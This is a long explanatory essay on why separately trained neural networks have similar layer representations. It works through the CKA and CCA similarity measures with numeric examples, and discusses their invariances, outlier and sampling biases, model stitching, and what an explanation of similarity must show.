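# Explaining why neural network layers have similar representations

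## What it means to compare two layers

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. An image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. The last layer produces an answer, such as a label for the image or a probability for each possible next word. Each number inside a layer comes from one unit (or neuron) and is called that unit's activation for the given input. Each layer also has adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it transforms its input. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the answers are good. The random starting point is called the seed, and two seeds give two separately trained networks.

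Separately trained networks end up with different weights but, very often, almost the same accuracy. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also compared their inner layers and found that, on several measures, corresponding layers resemble each other. The reason is unsettled. Some researchers suspect that much of the resemblance comes from the measures themselves. Others derive it from the training objective, trace it to architecture and data, or hold that good networks converge on the structure of the world they model, even when one models images and another models text. Another proposal, from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structure-preserving maps, is that similar networks are "naturally isomorphic". All of these proposals are meant to explain a similarity score, so it helps to know first how that score is calculated.

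### A layer as a matrix

Running $n$ inputs through a network and recording the outputs of one layer with $p$ units gives an $n \times p$ matrix. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) call this matrix the layer's representation in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of more than thirty measures. The same layer has a different representation for a different set of inputs.

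Two such matrices for the same inputs can't be compared by subtracting one from the other, because the order of the columns is arbitrary. If we copy a network and swap two units in a layer along with the weights attached to them, the copy computes exactly the same thing as the original, but the difference between the two matrices is not zero. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that two networks share their inputs, but their units have no direct correspondence.

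Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tested whether the units of one network can be paired with those of another. They used four image classifiers of the same design, trained from different seeds to accuracies between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. They correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another, then matched them up. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some units had almost perfect counterparts and others had no close counterpart. One possible explanation they considered is that two networks can divide the same work differently. If one network uses six units to cover the variation among faces and the other uses five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth unit with one that has nothing to do with faces. *Convergent Learning* concluded that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces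 but not the particular units that span them. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) searched for small sets of units that match across networks and found almost none, even in the layers closest to the input or output.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compares subspaces instead of individual units. It treats each unit's column as a vector with one coordinate per input, and a layer as the subspace that its columns span. It compares two layers using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a much older statistical method. CCA finds the weighted sum of the first layer's units and the weighted sum of the second layer's units that correlate most strongly, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations (or of their squares). Before applying CCA, SVCCA discards directions with very little variance, on the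 view that they are mostly noise. There is some evidence that the directions it finds matter to the network. In one layer of 512 units, the top 25 directions were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

### Centered kernel alignment, step by step

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses another method that avoids aligning units, called centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the inputs with each other inside each network, then compares the two resulting tables. Both networks receive the same inputs in the same order, so the tables line up without any matching.

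Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two representations. First subtract from each column its mean, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs. Then form $XX^\top$, the $n \times n$ table of dot products between rows, in which an entry is large and positive when the layer responds to two inputs in similar ways. Do the same for $Y$. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products. This sum equals $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Last, divide by the sizes of the two tables, so that the overall scale of the activations drops out:

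$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

This is linear CKA, the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is unrolled into one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of how similar two inputs are, but Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice made little difference in most of their experiments.

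A small case shows the formula at work. Suppose a layer in network A has two units, and four inputs produce the activations (2,2), (2,0), (0,2) and (0,0). Network B has the same activations, except that its first unit is three times as strong. After centering,

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\-1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\\-3&1\\-3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $Y^\top X$ has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is $144+16=160$. $X^\top X$ has 4 and 4 on the diagonal, which gives $\sqrt{32}\approx 5.66$. $Y^\top Y$ has 36 and 4, which gives $\sqrt{1312}\approx 36.22$. The score is $160/(5.66\times 36.22)$, about 0.78.

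The tables of dot products show why the similarity is below 1. In network A, the first two inputs have a dot product of 0, so they are no more alike than the first and third. In network B, the same two inputs are more alike because the first unit is three times as large. Their dot product is 8, compared with 10 for either input with itself. CCA still returns exactly 1 because it allows any rescaling of the units, and dividing B's first unit by three recovers A.

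If we rotate A's four points by 45 degrees without changing their scale, each new unit is an equal mixture of the two old ones. Its correlation with either old unit is only 0.71, up to sign, so a search for matching units would find a mediocre fit. But the rotation preserves every distance and angle between inputs, and CKA and CCA are both 1. The table below compares network A's original layer with several changed versions of it.

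| Change to the layer | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two units | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate the points by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply both units by 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 5 to the first unit everywhere | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply only the first unit by 3 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Add the first unit's activation to the second | 0.80 | 1 |

A measure is invariant to a change if the change leaves its score the same. CKA is invariant to reordering, rotating or reflecting a layer's units, to rescaling them all by the same factor, and to adding a constant to each unit's activations. CCA is invariant to all of these and to any other invertible linear change.

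Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote both formulas in terms of each representation's principal directions, the axes along which the activations vary most. CCA counts the overlap between every pair of directions equally, whereas CKA weights each overlap by the variance that the two directions carry. High-variance directions therefore dominate a CKA score, and the same weighting makes CKA sensitive to outliers. In the example, strengthening B's first unit a hundredfold makes the second unit nearly irrelevant to the geometry, but CKA is still 0.71. Redundancy also affects the score, since nine copies of A's first unit would give the same table of dot products as one unit three times as strong, and so the same 0.78. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives the general result that rescaling and duplicating features both shift the weights inside linear CKA.

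For these reasons, a score of 0.78 does not mean "78 per cent the same". Williams and colleagues observe that researchers usually read such scores as rankings, in which A is more like B than like C. Even rankings need some care, because CKA does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that two things close to a third cannot be too far from each other.

Neuroscientists compare brain recordings with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a close relative of CKA that tabulates distances between responses instead of dot products. Williams (2025) shows in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that the two methods coincide if RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centers the distance tables and compares them by cosine. The squared distance between two responses is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. Centering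 removes the squared lengths, and the factor of minus two cancels because both tables have it. The result does not cover versions of RSA that compare ranks.

### Which differences should count

Whether CCA's extra tolerance is an advantage depends on how networks use their activations. Raghu and colleagues favoured CCA because it can compare layers that have no natural alignment. Another reason to favour it is that if an invertible matrix $A$ transforms a layer's activations, the next layer can absorb $A^{-1}$ into its weights and leave the network's output unchanged. Network B above could divide one set of outgoing weights by three and then compute exactly what network A computes. On this view, the 0.78 reflects a difference that doesn't affect what the networks can compute.

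Kornblith and colleagues reply with a theorem. Let $s$ be any score with $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)$ for every invertible $A$. If $X$ and $Y$ are two $n \times p$ representations, both of rank $n$, then $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for every $Z$. Rank $n$ means that the $n$ rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many units as inputs. Some invertible matrix $A$ then maps each row of $X$ to the corresponding row of $Y$, so $Y=XA$ and the two scores are equal. A trained layer and a layer of random numbers would therefore get the same score if both had rank $n$. Centering lowers the maximum rank to $n-1$, and the same reasoning then applies at that rank. So if each layer in the four-input example had a third unit, linearly independent of the other two after centering, CCA would return 1 whatever the activations were.

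This is a practical limit more than a refutation, since one can often add inputs. But it matters for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. If every filter at every position counts as a unit, some of their layers have more units than the training set has images.

The second reply is that training by gradient descent does respond to scale. In the linear case, it fits the high-variance directions of the input first. Networks trained from different seeds also develop similar large principal directions, and because the distances between inputs depend mainly on those directions, the distances are similar too. A measure that ignores scale therefore misses something that recurs across seeds. That seems right, but it answers a different question from the one about outgoing weights. CKA measures how similarly two layers arrange the inputs, whereas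 CCA measures how well a linear map could turn one arrangement into the other. So a CKA below 1 doesn't prove that two networks compute different things. Kornblith and colleagues call measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem", because nobody has settled which aspects of a representation should count.

### Layers that match across networks

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks of identical design, each from a different random seed, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in each of the others and counted how often it was at the same position. They left out the output layer, which left nine candidates, so guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

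Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time. Linear regression managed 45.4 per cent, SVCCA 9.9 or 15.1 per cent, and plain CCA 1.4 or 10.6 per cent, where the paired figures reflect two ways of averaging the correlations. The theorem does not explain CCA's failure here, because even the widest layer produces only about 16,000 activations per image, fewer than the 50,000 training images. A plausible cause is the unequal width of the layers, which ranges from 64 to about 16,000 activations. A wide layer spans a large subspace and so correlates well with almost anything, which would explain how a measure can do worse than guessing.

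The results for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, fit this reading. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the check on ten translation networks, whose encoder layers all have the same width, using about 75,000 word tokens as inputs. Every measure passed, with CCA on squared correlations identifying the right layer in 88 to 95 per cent of cases and linear CKA in 74 to 96 per cent, depending on where in the layer they read the activations. The claim that CKA succeeds where CCA fails therefore holds for the convolutional networks but not for these transformers.

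The check is somewhat circular, since it assumes that corresponding layers should be the most similar and then favours the measure that agrees. But CKA's formula contains no information about a layer's position, and a score of 99.3 per cent would be very hard to reach if there were no regularity to find. The check does not explain what produces that regularity.

The same experiments also found similar layers in networks that differed in more than their random seed. CKA matched layers between convolutional networks with and without residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). When Kornblith and colleagues made a network deeper, the new layers fell between the old ones, as if the same sequence had been stretched. Wider networks resembled each other more, with CKA approaching 1 as width grew, and early layers reached high similarity at smaller widths. Networks trained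 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, had similar early layers but different late ones. Both were much less similar to untrained networks.

Language models show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 models from five developers, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. For each of 2,048 web texts, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations at a given layer. They then scored two layers by the share of these nearest neighbours they had in common, rather than by CKA. In every pair of models, layers at proportional depths scored higher on average than other pairs of layers, and a statistical test that allows for the dependence between adjacent layers confirmed this for each pair of models. Within a single model, the neighbours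 changed with depth. The models seem to arrange the texts in a similar series of ways, stretched or squeezed to fit the number of layers. The pattern depended somewhat on the inputs and was clearest on web text.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026), however, reports that the middle layers of four transformers look different from one another, and that matching layer $k$ of one model with layer $k$ of another is not meaningful. This observation is based on two-dimensional projections and concerns layers with the same number, whereas Wolfram and Schein matched layers at proportional depths. It is a reason to be cautious about how far the correspondence extends, but hardly enough to overturn it.

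### From a score to a reason

A high CKA means that two tables of dot products are similar, but it doesn't identify what the two layers have in common. Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, criticize similarity measures generally for this. In practice, two features are hardly ever at a distance of exactly zero, so the scores don't establish which features are the same. Chen and colleagues set out to define sameness by what features do in the network.

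Breaking a similarity score down by direction can sometimes show in what respect two layers agree. Kornblith and colleagues did this for two CIFAR-10 networks and found that the agreement was mostly in the directions with the largest variance. In the last layer before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes. This helps show what the networks share, at least in that layer, but it fits several explanations equally well. The classes come from the data, the training objective rewards separating them, and a measure weighted by variance would favour high-variance directions anyway.

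A high score also doesn't show that learning contributed to the similarity. In contrast to the results on CIFAR-10, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that randomly initialised language models had higher CKA scores in their middle layers than trained ones.

An example from Wolfram and Schein shows the difference between identifying what two layers have in common and explaining why they have it in common. For one web text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten nearest neighbours. The shared texts looked arbitrary at first, but many of them ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. At Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40, the models agreed on six of ten neighbours, none of which had been among Llama's neighbours at layer 10, and Wolfram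 and Schein could not find a property these texts shared. They point out that even in the Twitter case, naming the property would not explain why two models from different companies both respond to it, and at corresponding depths, and they do not claim to know why.

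## What an explanation of similarity has to show

In the four-input example above, we know how the score of 0.78 comes about, how to turn B's layer into A's, and why the layers differ, since we built them that way. These answer three separate questions: what the score depends on, how the two networks are related, and what caused that relation. For trained networks, all three questions are open, and it is easy to answer one and think the others are settled.

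We can fully explain a similarity score without knowing how the two representations are related. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that CKA and RSA quantify agreement without revealing how to transform one representation into the other. Even if we found a rule that turned every layer of one network into the corresponding layer of another, we might not know why it held. It might hold because the networks saw the same images, because they have the same architecture, or because any network that does the task well has to work this way.

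The main views address different questions. One concerns the similarity score, and holds that the measure and the test inputs produce much of it. If this view were entirely right, the others would have little left to explain. The proposal from category theory concerns the relation between the networks' representations. Chen and colleagues call the features of two networks functionally equivalent if there are reversible translations, one for each layer, that fit together with the layers of both networks, but this definition doesn't explain why training would produce such networks. The remaining views concern causes: the training objective, the architecture, data and course of learning, or the structure of the world. The case for the training objective rests on identifiability theorems, under which models with the same output distribution must have the same representations up to a stated class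 of transformations. These theorems also specify a relation, so if their assumptions held, they would address both the relation and its cause. The views are therefore not all rivals, since the features of two networks could be functionally equivalent because of the training objective.

Which question matters also depends on the researcher's aim. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews comparisons of brains, minds and machines and distinguishes three aims. Some researchers measure how similar two systems are. Others build a bridge between systems, as when neuroscientists map several people's brain scans into a common space to pool the data. Others try to increase the similarity, for instance by training a small network to imitate a large one. The paper places the search for causes under measuring, since one way to find a cause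 is to see under which conditions the similarity score rises. A map that works as a bridge may be useless as an explanation, though. A flexible map that connects an image model to a text model and works on new data is a successful bridge, but its flexibility makes it weaker evidence that the two models were already alike, because the map itself may create much of the match.

### What a measure should ignore

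Klabunde and colleagues write that a similarity measure should be invariant to exactly those transformations under which we count two representations as equivalent. The usual classes of transformations are nested. Reordering units is a special case of rotating and reflecting, which is a special case of an invertible linear transformation, and affine transformations also allow adding a constant. This requirement doesn't determine which class to choose, and even a rotation can matter. In some word embeddings, each axis is a scale between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", and a rotation would mix the scales.

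In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) propose choosing a similarity measure that ignores any change that leaves the "quality" of a representation the same, though they admit that it is hard to say which changes these are. For example, shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way is an orthogonal transformation, so CKA can't detect it. But the shuffle destroys the image's spatial structure, which a convolutional network relies on because its filters combine values from neighbouring positions.

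CKA can also fall when a representation hasn't changed in any way that matters. Bansal and colleagues imagine this happening when a thousand coordinates of random noise are added to a representation. It also happens in the four-input example if network A gets a third unit, with activations 2, 0, 0 and 2, that the next layer multiplies by zero. The network's output is unchanged, but CKA between the old layer and the new one is 0.82. Deleting the useless unit would restore the old layer, but deletion isn't invertible, so it belongs to none of the classes above. A change can therefore preserve quality without being invertible, even though some orthogonal changes damage it.

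Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by judging a representation's quality by how useful it is. They feed the representation into the later layers of another network through a simple trained map, a method called stitching, and measure how much accuracy drops. The noise coordinates do not lower accuracy because the map can discard them. As they acknowledge, the result depends on the task. For example, a unit that is useless for telling cats from dogs may be useful for telling day from night.

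Probably no single notion of quality would settle the matter. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a system that encodes signal A in 99 per cent of its neurons and signal B in 1 per cent, and another with the proportions reversed. Regression would rate the two as identical, because it can recover both signals from either system. RSA would rate them as very dissimilar. If the signals are uncorrelated and equally strong in each neuron, linear CKA is about 0.02. Neither result is wrong, because the methods measure different kinds of similarity, as CCA and CKA do. An explanation of a high score therefore has to start from the kind of similarity that the score measures.

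### Five tests

There is no agreed standard for what an explanation of similarity must show beyond a similarity score, but five tests seem reasonable. An explanation should specify in advance which translations between representations are allowed, take into account what later layers compute, name a cause that experimenters can vary, predict where similarity fails, and beat a chance baseline. The tests about translations, later layers and chance come from work on comparing networks. The tests about causes and failures extend what Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, ask of theories of deep learning in general.

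### Why the translations have to come first

If every translation is permitted, almost any two networks count as isomorphic. Let A and B be networks with the same number of layers, and let $a_l(x)$ and $b_l(x)$ be their activations at layer $l$ for an input $x$. Layer $l+1$ of A is a function $f_{l+1}$ that maps $a_l(x)$ to $a_{l+1}(x)$, and $g_{l+1}$ is the corresponding function for B. Assume only that no two inputs in the data have the same activations at any layer of either network.

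Now define a translation $\tau_l$ from B to A by $\tau_l(b_l(x))=a_l(x)$. It works like a lookup table: find the input that produced this activation in B, and return A's activation for that input. Because the inputs stay distinct, each entry is unambiguous and the table also works in reverse. Naturality requires that translating and then applying A's layer gives the same result as applying B's layer and then translating. It does:

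$$f_{l+1}(\tau_l(b_l(x)))=f_{l+1}(a_l(x))=a_{l+1}(x)=\tau_{l+1}(b_{l+1}(x))=\tau_{l+1}(g_{l+1}(b_l(x)))$$

This holds at every layer for every input in the data. The argument uses nothing else about the networks, so A could be a good image classifier and B could have random weights.

Two natural repairs are not enough. We might require the translation to leave the networks' outputs unchanged. This adds only the condition that A and B give the same answers on the data, which does not constrain their inner layers. Or we might require the two routes to agree for every possible activation, not just those that the data produce. This is stricter, but any two networks can still meet it if all their layers have the same width and are invertible. Starting with the identity at the input, we can set $\tau_{l+1}=f_{l+1}\circ\tau_l\circ g_{l+1}^{-1}$ at each step. If the layers are invertible matrices,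 these translations are also linear. This construction fails for many real networks because they contain steps that lose information, such as setting negative values to zero.

The problem applies to Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires an "invertible transformation" at each layer and checks the condition only on the data. In their commentary they refer to invertible linear transformations, and later they assume that every translation is a permutation, which just reorders the units. They describe natural isomorphism as a non-trivial condition, which is fair for permutations, but the lookup table satisfies the definition as worded.

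Restrictions differ in how many inputs it takes to refute a match. An affine map can generally match two layers of $p$ units exactly on up to $p+1$ inputs, as in the theorem about CCA in the previous section, so only further inputs test it. A permutation can change only the order of the units, so even one input can refute it. A lookup table gets a new entry with every input, so no amount of data can refute it.

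A lookup table also has no entries for new inputs, which suggests checking translations on new data. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend this for flexible maps, because in high-dimensional spaces some nonlinear map from one representation to the other is likely to exist. But this check may not be enough, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found in the closely related problem of translating between a network and an algorithm. In this approach, a network implements an algorithm if a reversible map of its activations isolates the algorithm's variables. To test this, researchers replace one of the isolated values with its value for another input and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

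Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few conditions, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task if the maps are unrestricted. One condition is that the network keeps its inputs distinct at every layer, as in the argument above. They also showed that transformers almost surely meet this condition before training, if one ignores rounding.

They then trained such maps on Pythia, a family of language models, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The 410-million-weight model began to manage this only around training step 3,000. Yet a sufficiently complex nonlinear map gave near-perfect results at every stage of the model's training, even when the weights were random, and on test cases the map had not seen. Orthogonal maps came close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

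So a restriction can make the result depend on what the network has learned, but that doesn't mean linear maps are the right restriction. Networks may encode some things nonlinearly. A linear map would miss them, while a map flexible enough to find them may itself create the match. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these two risks. Work on stitching usually uses affine maps, according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025). Choosing a class of maps beforehand makes the claim of sameness falsifiable, though it doesn't make the class correct.

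### What the later layers do with it

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) separates representational similarity, which compares statistics of two sets of activations, from functional similarity, which concerns the functions that produce and process them. Representational similarity can stay almost perfect when functional similarity is lost. For example, suppose the next layer reads only the second unit of the version of B whose first unit is a hundred times as strong as A's. Replacing that second unit with one of the same strength that is uncorrelated with both original units removes everything the next layer was using. Yet CKA between the layer before and after the replacement differs from 1 by only about one part in a hundred million.

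Good performance after a translation is not sufficient either. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used a trained map to join layers of small image classifiers. They reached high accuracy even when the layers were far apart, as long as the layer supplying the activations came from later in its network than the layer it replaced. They suspect that the map does not reproduce the receiving network's usual activations, but produces different ones that lead to similar answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate how different processes can give the same answers with quicksort and bubblesort, two algorithms that sort a list by different steps. A translation should therefore match the activations as well as preserve the output.

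### Causes, failures and chance

Neural networks are unusually well suited to testing causal explanations. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of a deep learning system: architecture, data, task and learning rule. They note that all four are explicit and that researchers can measure everything that happens during training. An experimenter can change one ingredient and hold the others fixed. If the training objective produces the similarity, changing the objective should alter the similarity in a predictable way, and changing the seed should matter little. A natural isomorphism does not identify any ingredient as the cause. The view that networks converge on the structure of the world is harder to test this way, because nobody can retrain a network in a different world. Its defenders have to vary a stand-in for the world, such as the range of data or tasks.

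Simon and colleagues also want a theory to make predictions that experiments can check and to have clearly stated limits. A theory of similarity should therefore specify which networks or layers should not match. Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme scenarios that lead to different predictions. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each training run produces internal representations that are incompatible with those of any other run. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks have similar internal representations. Early layers from one successful network should then work in another with little loss in performance, and layers from a better network should improve a weaker one. The second prediction is more demanding because a better network could have learned features that the weaker one cannot use.

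Some findings in the previous section serve as tests of this kind. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers and different late ones, so an account based on the data should explain why the layers start to differ at the depth they do. An account based on learning has to explain why some language models had higher CKA in their middle layers before training than after.

That last case shows why a baseline matters. To check that their maps were not too flexible, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one. Performance dropped badly, especially when the untrained network provided many of the layers. When they retrained all the later layers instead, the test could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps have the same weakness, since a near-perfect result for a trained model means little if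 random weights give one too.

An untrained network still has an architecture and receives real inputs, and both may make its layers resemble another network's, so it is not a pure chance baseline. Shuffling the inputs of one network relative to the other removes the correspondence between rows and shows what score the measure gives when there is nothing to match. Comparing a trained pair with an untrained pair instead measures how much similarity training added. If a similarity score beats the shuffled baseline but not the untrained one, the similarity may still be real, in which case the architecture or the inputs explain it, rather than what the networks learned.

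## The view that the measure and the test inputs produce the similarity

The shuffled baseline is a limited safeguard, because two layers can beat it while having little in common beyond a strong response to one odd input or a separation of dogs from cars. A sceptic can argue from such cases that much of the reported similarity comes from the formula and the choice of inputs. If so, researchers should examine how a high score was calculated before looking for a law of learning to explain it.

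### One input can decide the score

Suppose networks A and B each have a layer with one unit. On four inputs, A's unit has the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, and B's has the values 1, −1, 1 and −1. Knowing A's value on one of these inputs doesn't help predict B's, and the correlation between the two units is 0. For single units, linear CKA is the squared correlation, so it is also 0.

Now add a fifth input, to which both units respond with 100. The mean of each unit rises to 20, so after centering the two layers are

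$$x=(-19,-19,-21,-21,80),\qquad y=(-19,-21,-19,-21,80)$$

Their dot product is 8,000 and each has a squared length of 8,004, so CKA is $(8000/8004)^2$, or about 0.999. The two networks differ as much as before on the first four inputs, but nearly all of the score comes from the fifth input, which is unusual in both.

The fifth input doesn't have to be so extreme. If both units respond to it with the value $v$, CKA is $(v^2/(v^2+5))^2$, which is 0.41 for $v=3$ and 0.91 for $v=10$. Adding ordinary inputs weakens the effect, but it takes many of them. Suppose each unit responds to 10,000 ordinary inputs with 1 and −1 in equal numbers, and the responses are uncorrelated between the networks. Adding one input to which both units respond with 100 raises CKA from 0 to 0.25, and adding ten such inputs raises it to 0.83.

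An outlier in only one of the networks has the opposite effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result about this. They compare a centered representation with a copy of it in which a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs stay where they are and the rest all move a distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

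$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{q}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the inputs that stayed, $q$ is the average squared length of all the inputs before the move, and $d$ is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the representation uses. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, then $d=(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$. This equals 1 when one direction carries all the variance and the number of directions when they all carry the same amount.

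For the two-unit network with four inputs in the first section, moving one input far away lowers CKA from 1 to $3\times\tfrac{1}{9}\times\sqrt{2}\approx 0.47$. With 10,000 inputs and ten effective dimensions, moving one typical input far enough would lower CKA to about 0.0003, although the other 9,999 have not moved. The formula does not depend on the direction of the move, so CKA falls by the same amount even if the move is orthogonal to the next layer's weights and therefore does not change that layer's output.

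Davari and colleagues tested CKA on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They found the boundaries that best separate the ten classes in the last layer before the output, then moved one class's representations away from the others without crossing any boundary. CKA between the original and altered layers soon dropped towards 0, though the same linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Moving a single image's representation out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but only when it was moved relatively far.

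### Changing the scores but not the answers

The same researchers then tested how much they could change the CKA scores of a working network. They took a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 85.9 per cent and trained it further to keep its original outputs while moving the grid of CKA scores between its layers towards a target they had chosen. They could make all the layers look alike (accuracy 85.5 per cent) or as different as possible (85.4 per cent). They could also make the grid resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracy falling by about half a percentage point. When they plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers all looked alike, they found that a group of images from a single class had moved far away from the rest, although the training goals did not specify this change.

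This shows that a network's answers don't determine the CKA scores between its layers. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because they aren't trained to make their CKA scores form a picture. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on earlier work with CKA, and that the transformations they describe may never arise in many applications. They are most concerned about cases where researchers don't know or control how a model was trained, as with many models downloaded from the internet.

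Another of their experiments involves no manipulation and is harder to dismiss. They compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels, which could only memorize the images, and with an untrained one. Both of these networks had fairly high CKA with the normal network in the early layers. But the filters in those layers looked completely different, and simple classifiers trained on the layers' activations confirmed that the layers were not equally useful. So two networks can have fairly high CKA in an early layer without both having learned something useful, and similar architecture and identical images seem to be enough to produce it.

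### Few inputs and many units

CKA can be biased even without outliers. This bias comes from the diagonal of the table of dot products, where each input is compared with itself. Suppose a layer has $p$ independent random units with variance 1. The dot product of an input with itself is a sum of $p$ squares, so it is about $p$. The dot product of two different inputs is a sum of $p$ terms with random signs, so its size is about $\sqrt{p}$. In a table for $n$ inputs, the squared diagonal entries add up to about $np^2$ and the other squared entries to about $n^2p$.

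A second random layer of the same width has the same large diagonal, and its other entries are unrelated to the first layer's. Only the diagonals agree, so CKA is roughly

$$\frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p}=\frac{p}{p+n}$$

With 1,000 units per layer, two unrelated layers would score about 0.91 on 100 inputs, 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and 0.09 on 10,000. The problem is milder in real networks because their units are correlated. The participation ratio then replaces $p$, and it is usually far smaller than the number of units.

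In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show how misleading this can be in practice. They compared two image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity. Such recordings always cover few inputs, in this case 720 images for the brain scans and 1,854 for the magnetic recordings. Plain CKA gave high scores, even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. When they shuffled the brain data so that its rows no longer matched the images, the score for the scans fell slightly and the score for the magnetic recordings didn't change.

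The remedy is to leave out the diagonal and adjust the rest of the formula to match. Kornblith and colleagues adopted such a correction in an update of their paper. In Murphy and colleagues' tests, the corrected measure gave scores of about 0 for both random and shuffled data. A small positive score remained for the brain scans but none for the magnetic recordings, so the apparent similarity in those recordings had come entirely from the formula.

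The corrected score is too low on average when researchers record only some of the units, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. If both populations have a participation ratio of $d$ and the researchers record $Q$ units from each, the paper's approximation amounts to dividing the true CKA by $1+(d-1)/Q$. The paper simulates two identical populations with 300 dimensions, for which the true score is 1. With 200 recorded units from each, the formula gives a score of 0.40. Much as before, the bias arises because the denominator of CKA compares each population with itself. It therefore includes comparisons of each recorded unit with itself, which make it too large, whereas the numerator compares only different units.

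Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling, though a small bias remains because CKA is a ratio. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They instead study the squared distance between the two tables, which does have an unbiased estimator. But unlike CKA, this distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, and they do not present it as a better measure in general.

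For artificial networks, a researcher can usually avoid the bias by reading every unit and adding more inputs. The bias also can't account for the most striking result in the first section. Even 16,000 independent units, as many as in the widest layer of those CIFAR-10 networks, would produce a chance score of only about 0.24 on 50,000 images. More importantly, the bias rises with the effective dimensions of each layer separately, so for every layer in one network it would favour whichever layer in the other has the most dimensions. Layers would then match their counterparts about one time in nine, but Kornblith and colleagues found that they matched 99.3 per cent of the time.

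### Long runs of similar layers

The most thorough attempt to trace a CKA pattern to particular inputs concerns layers of the same network. In very wide or very deep image classifiers, dozens of consecutive layers can have CKA scores close to 1 with each other. They form a bright square on a grid of scores for all pairs of layers, so the pattern is called block structure. It appears when a network is large relative to the amount of training data. One possible interpretation is that the layers in the block are redundant and do almost nothing.

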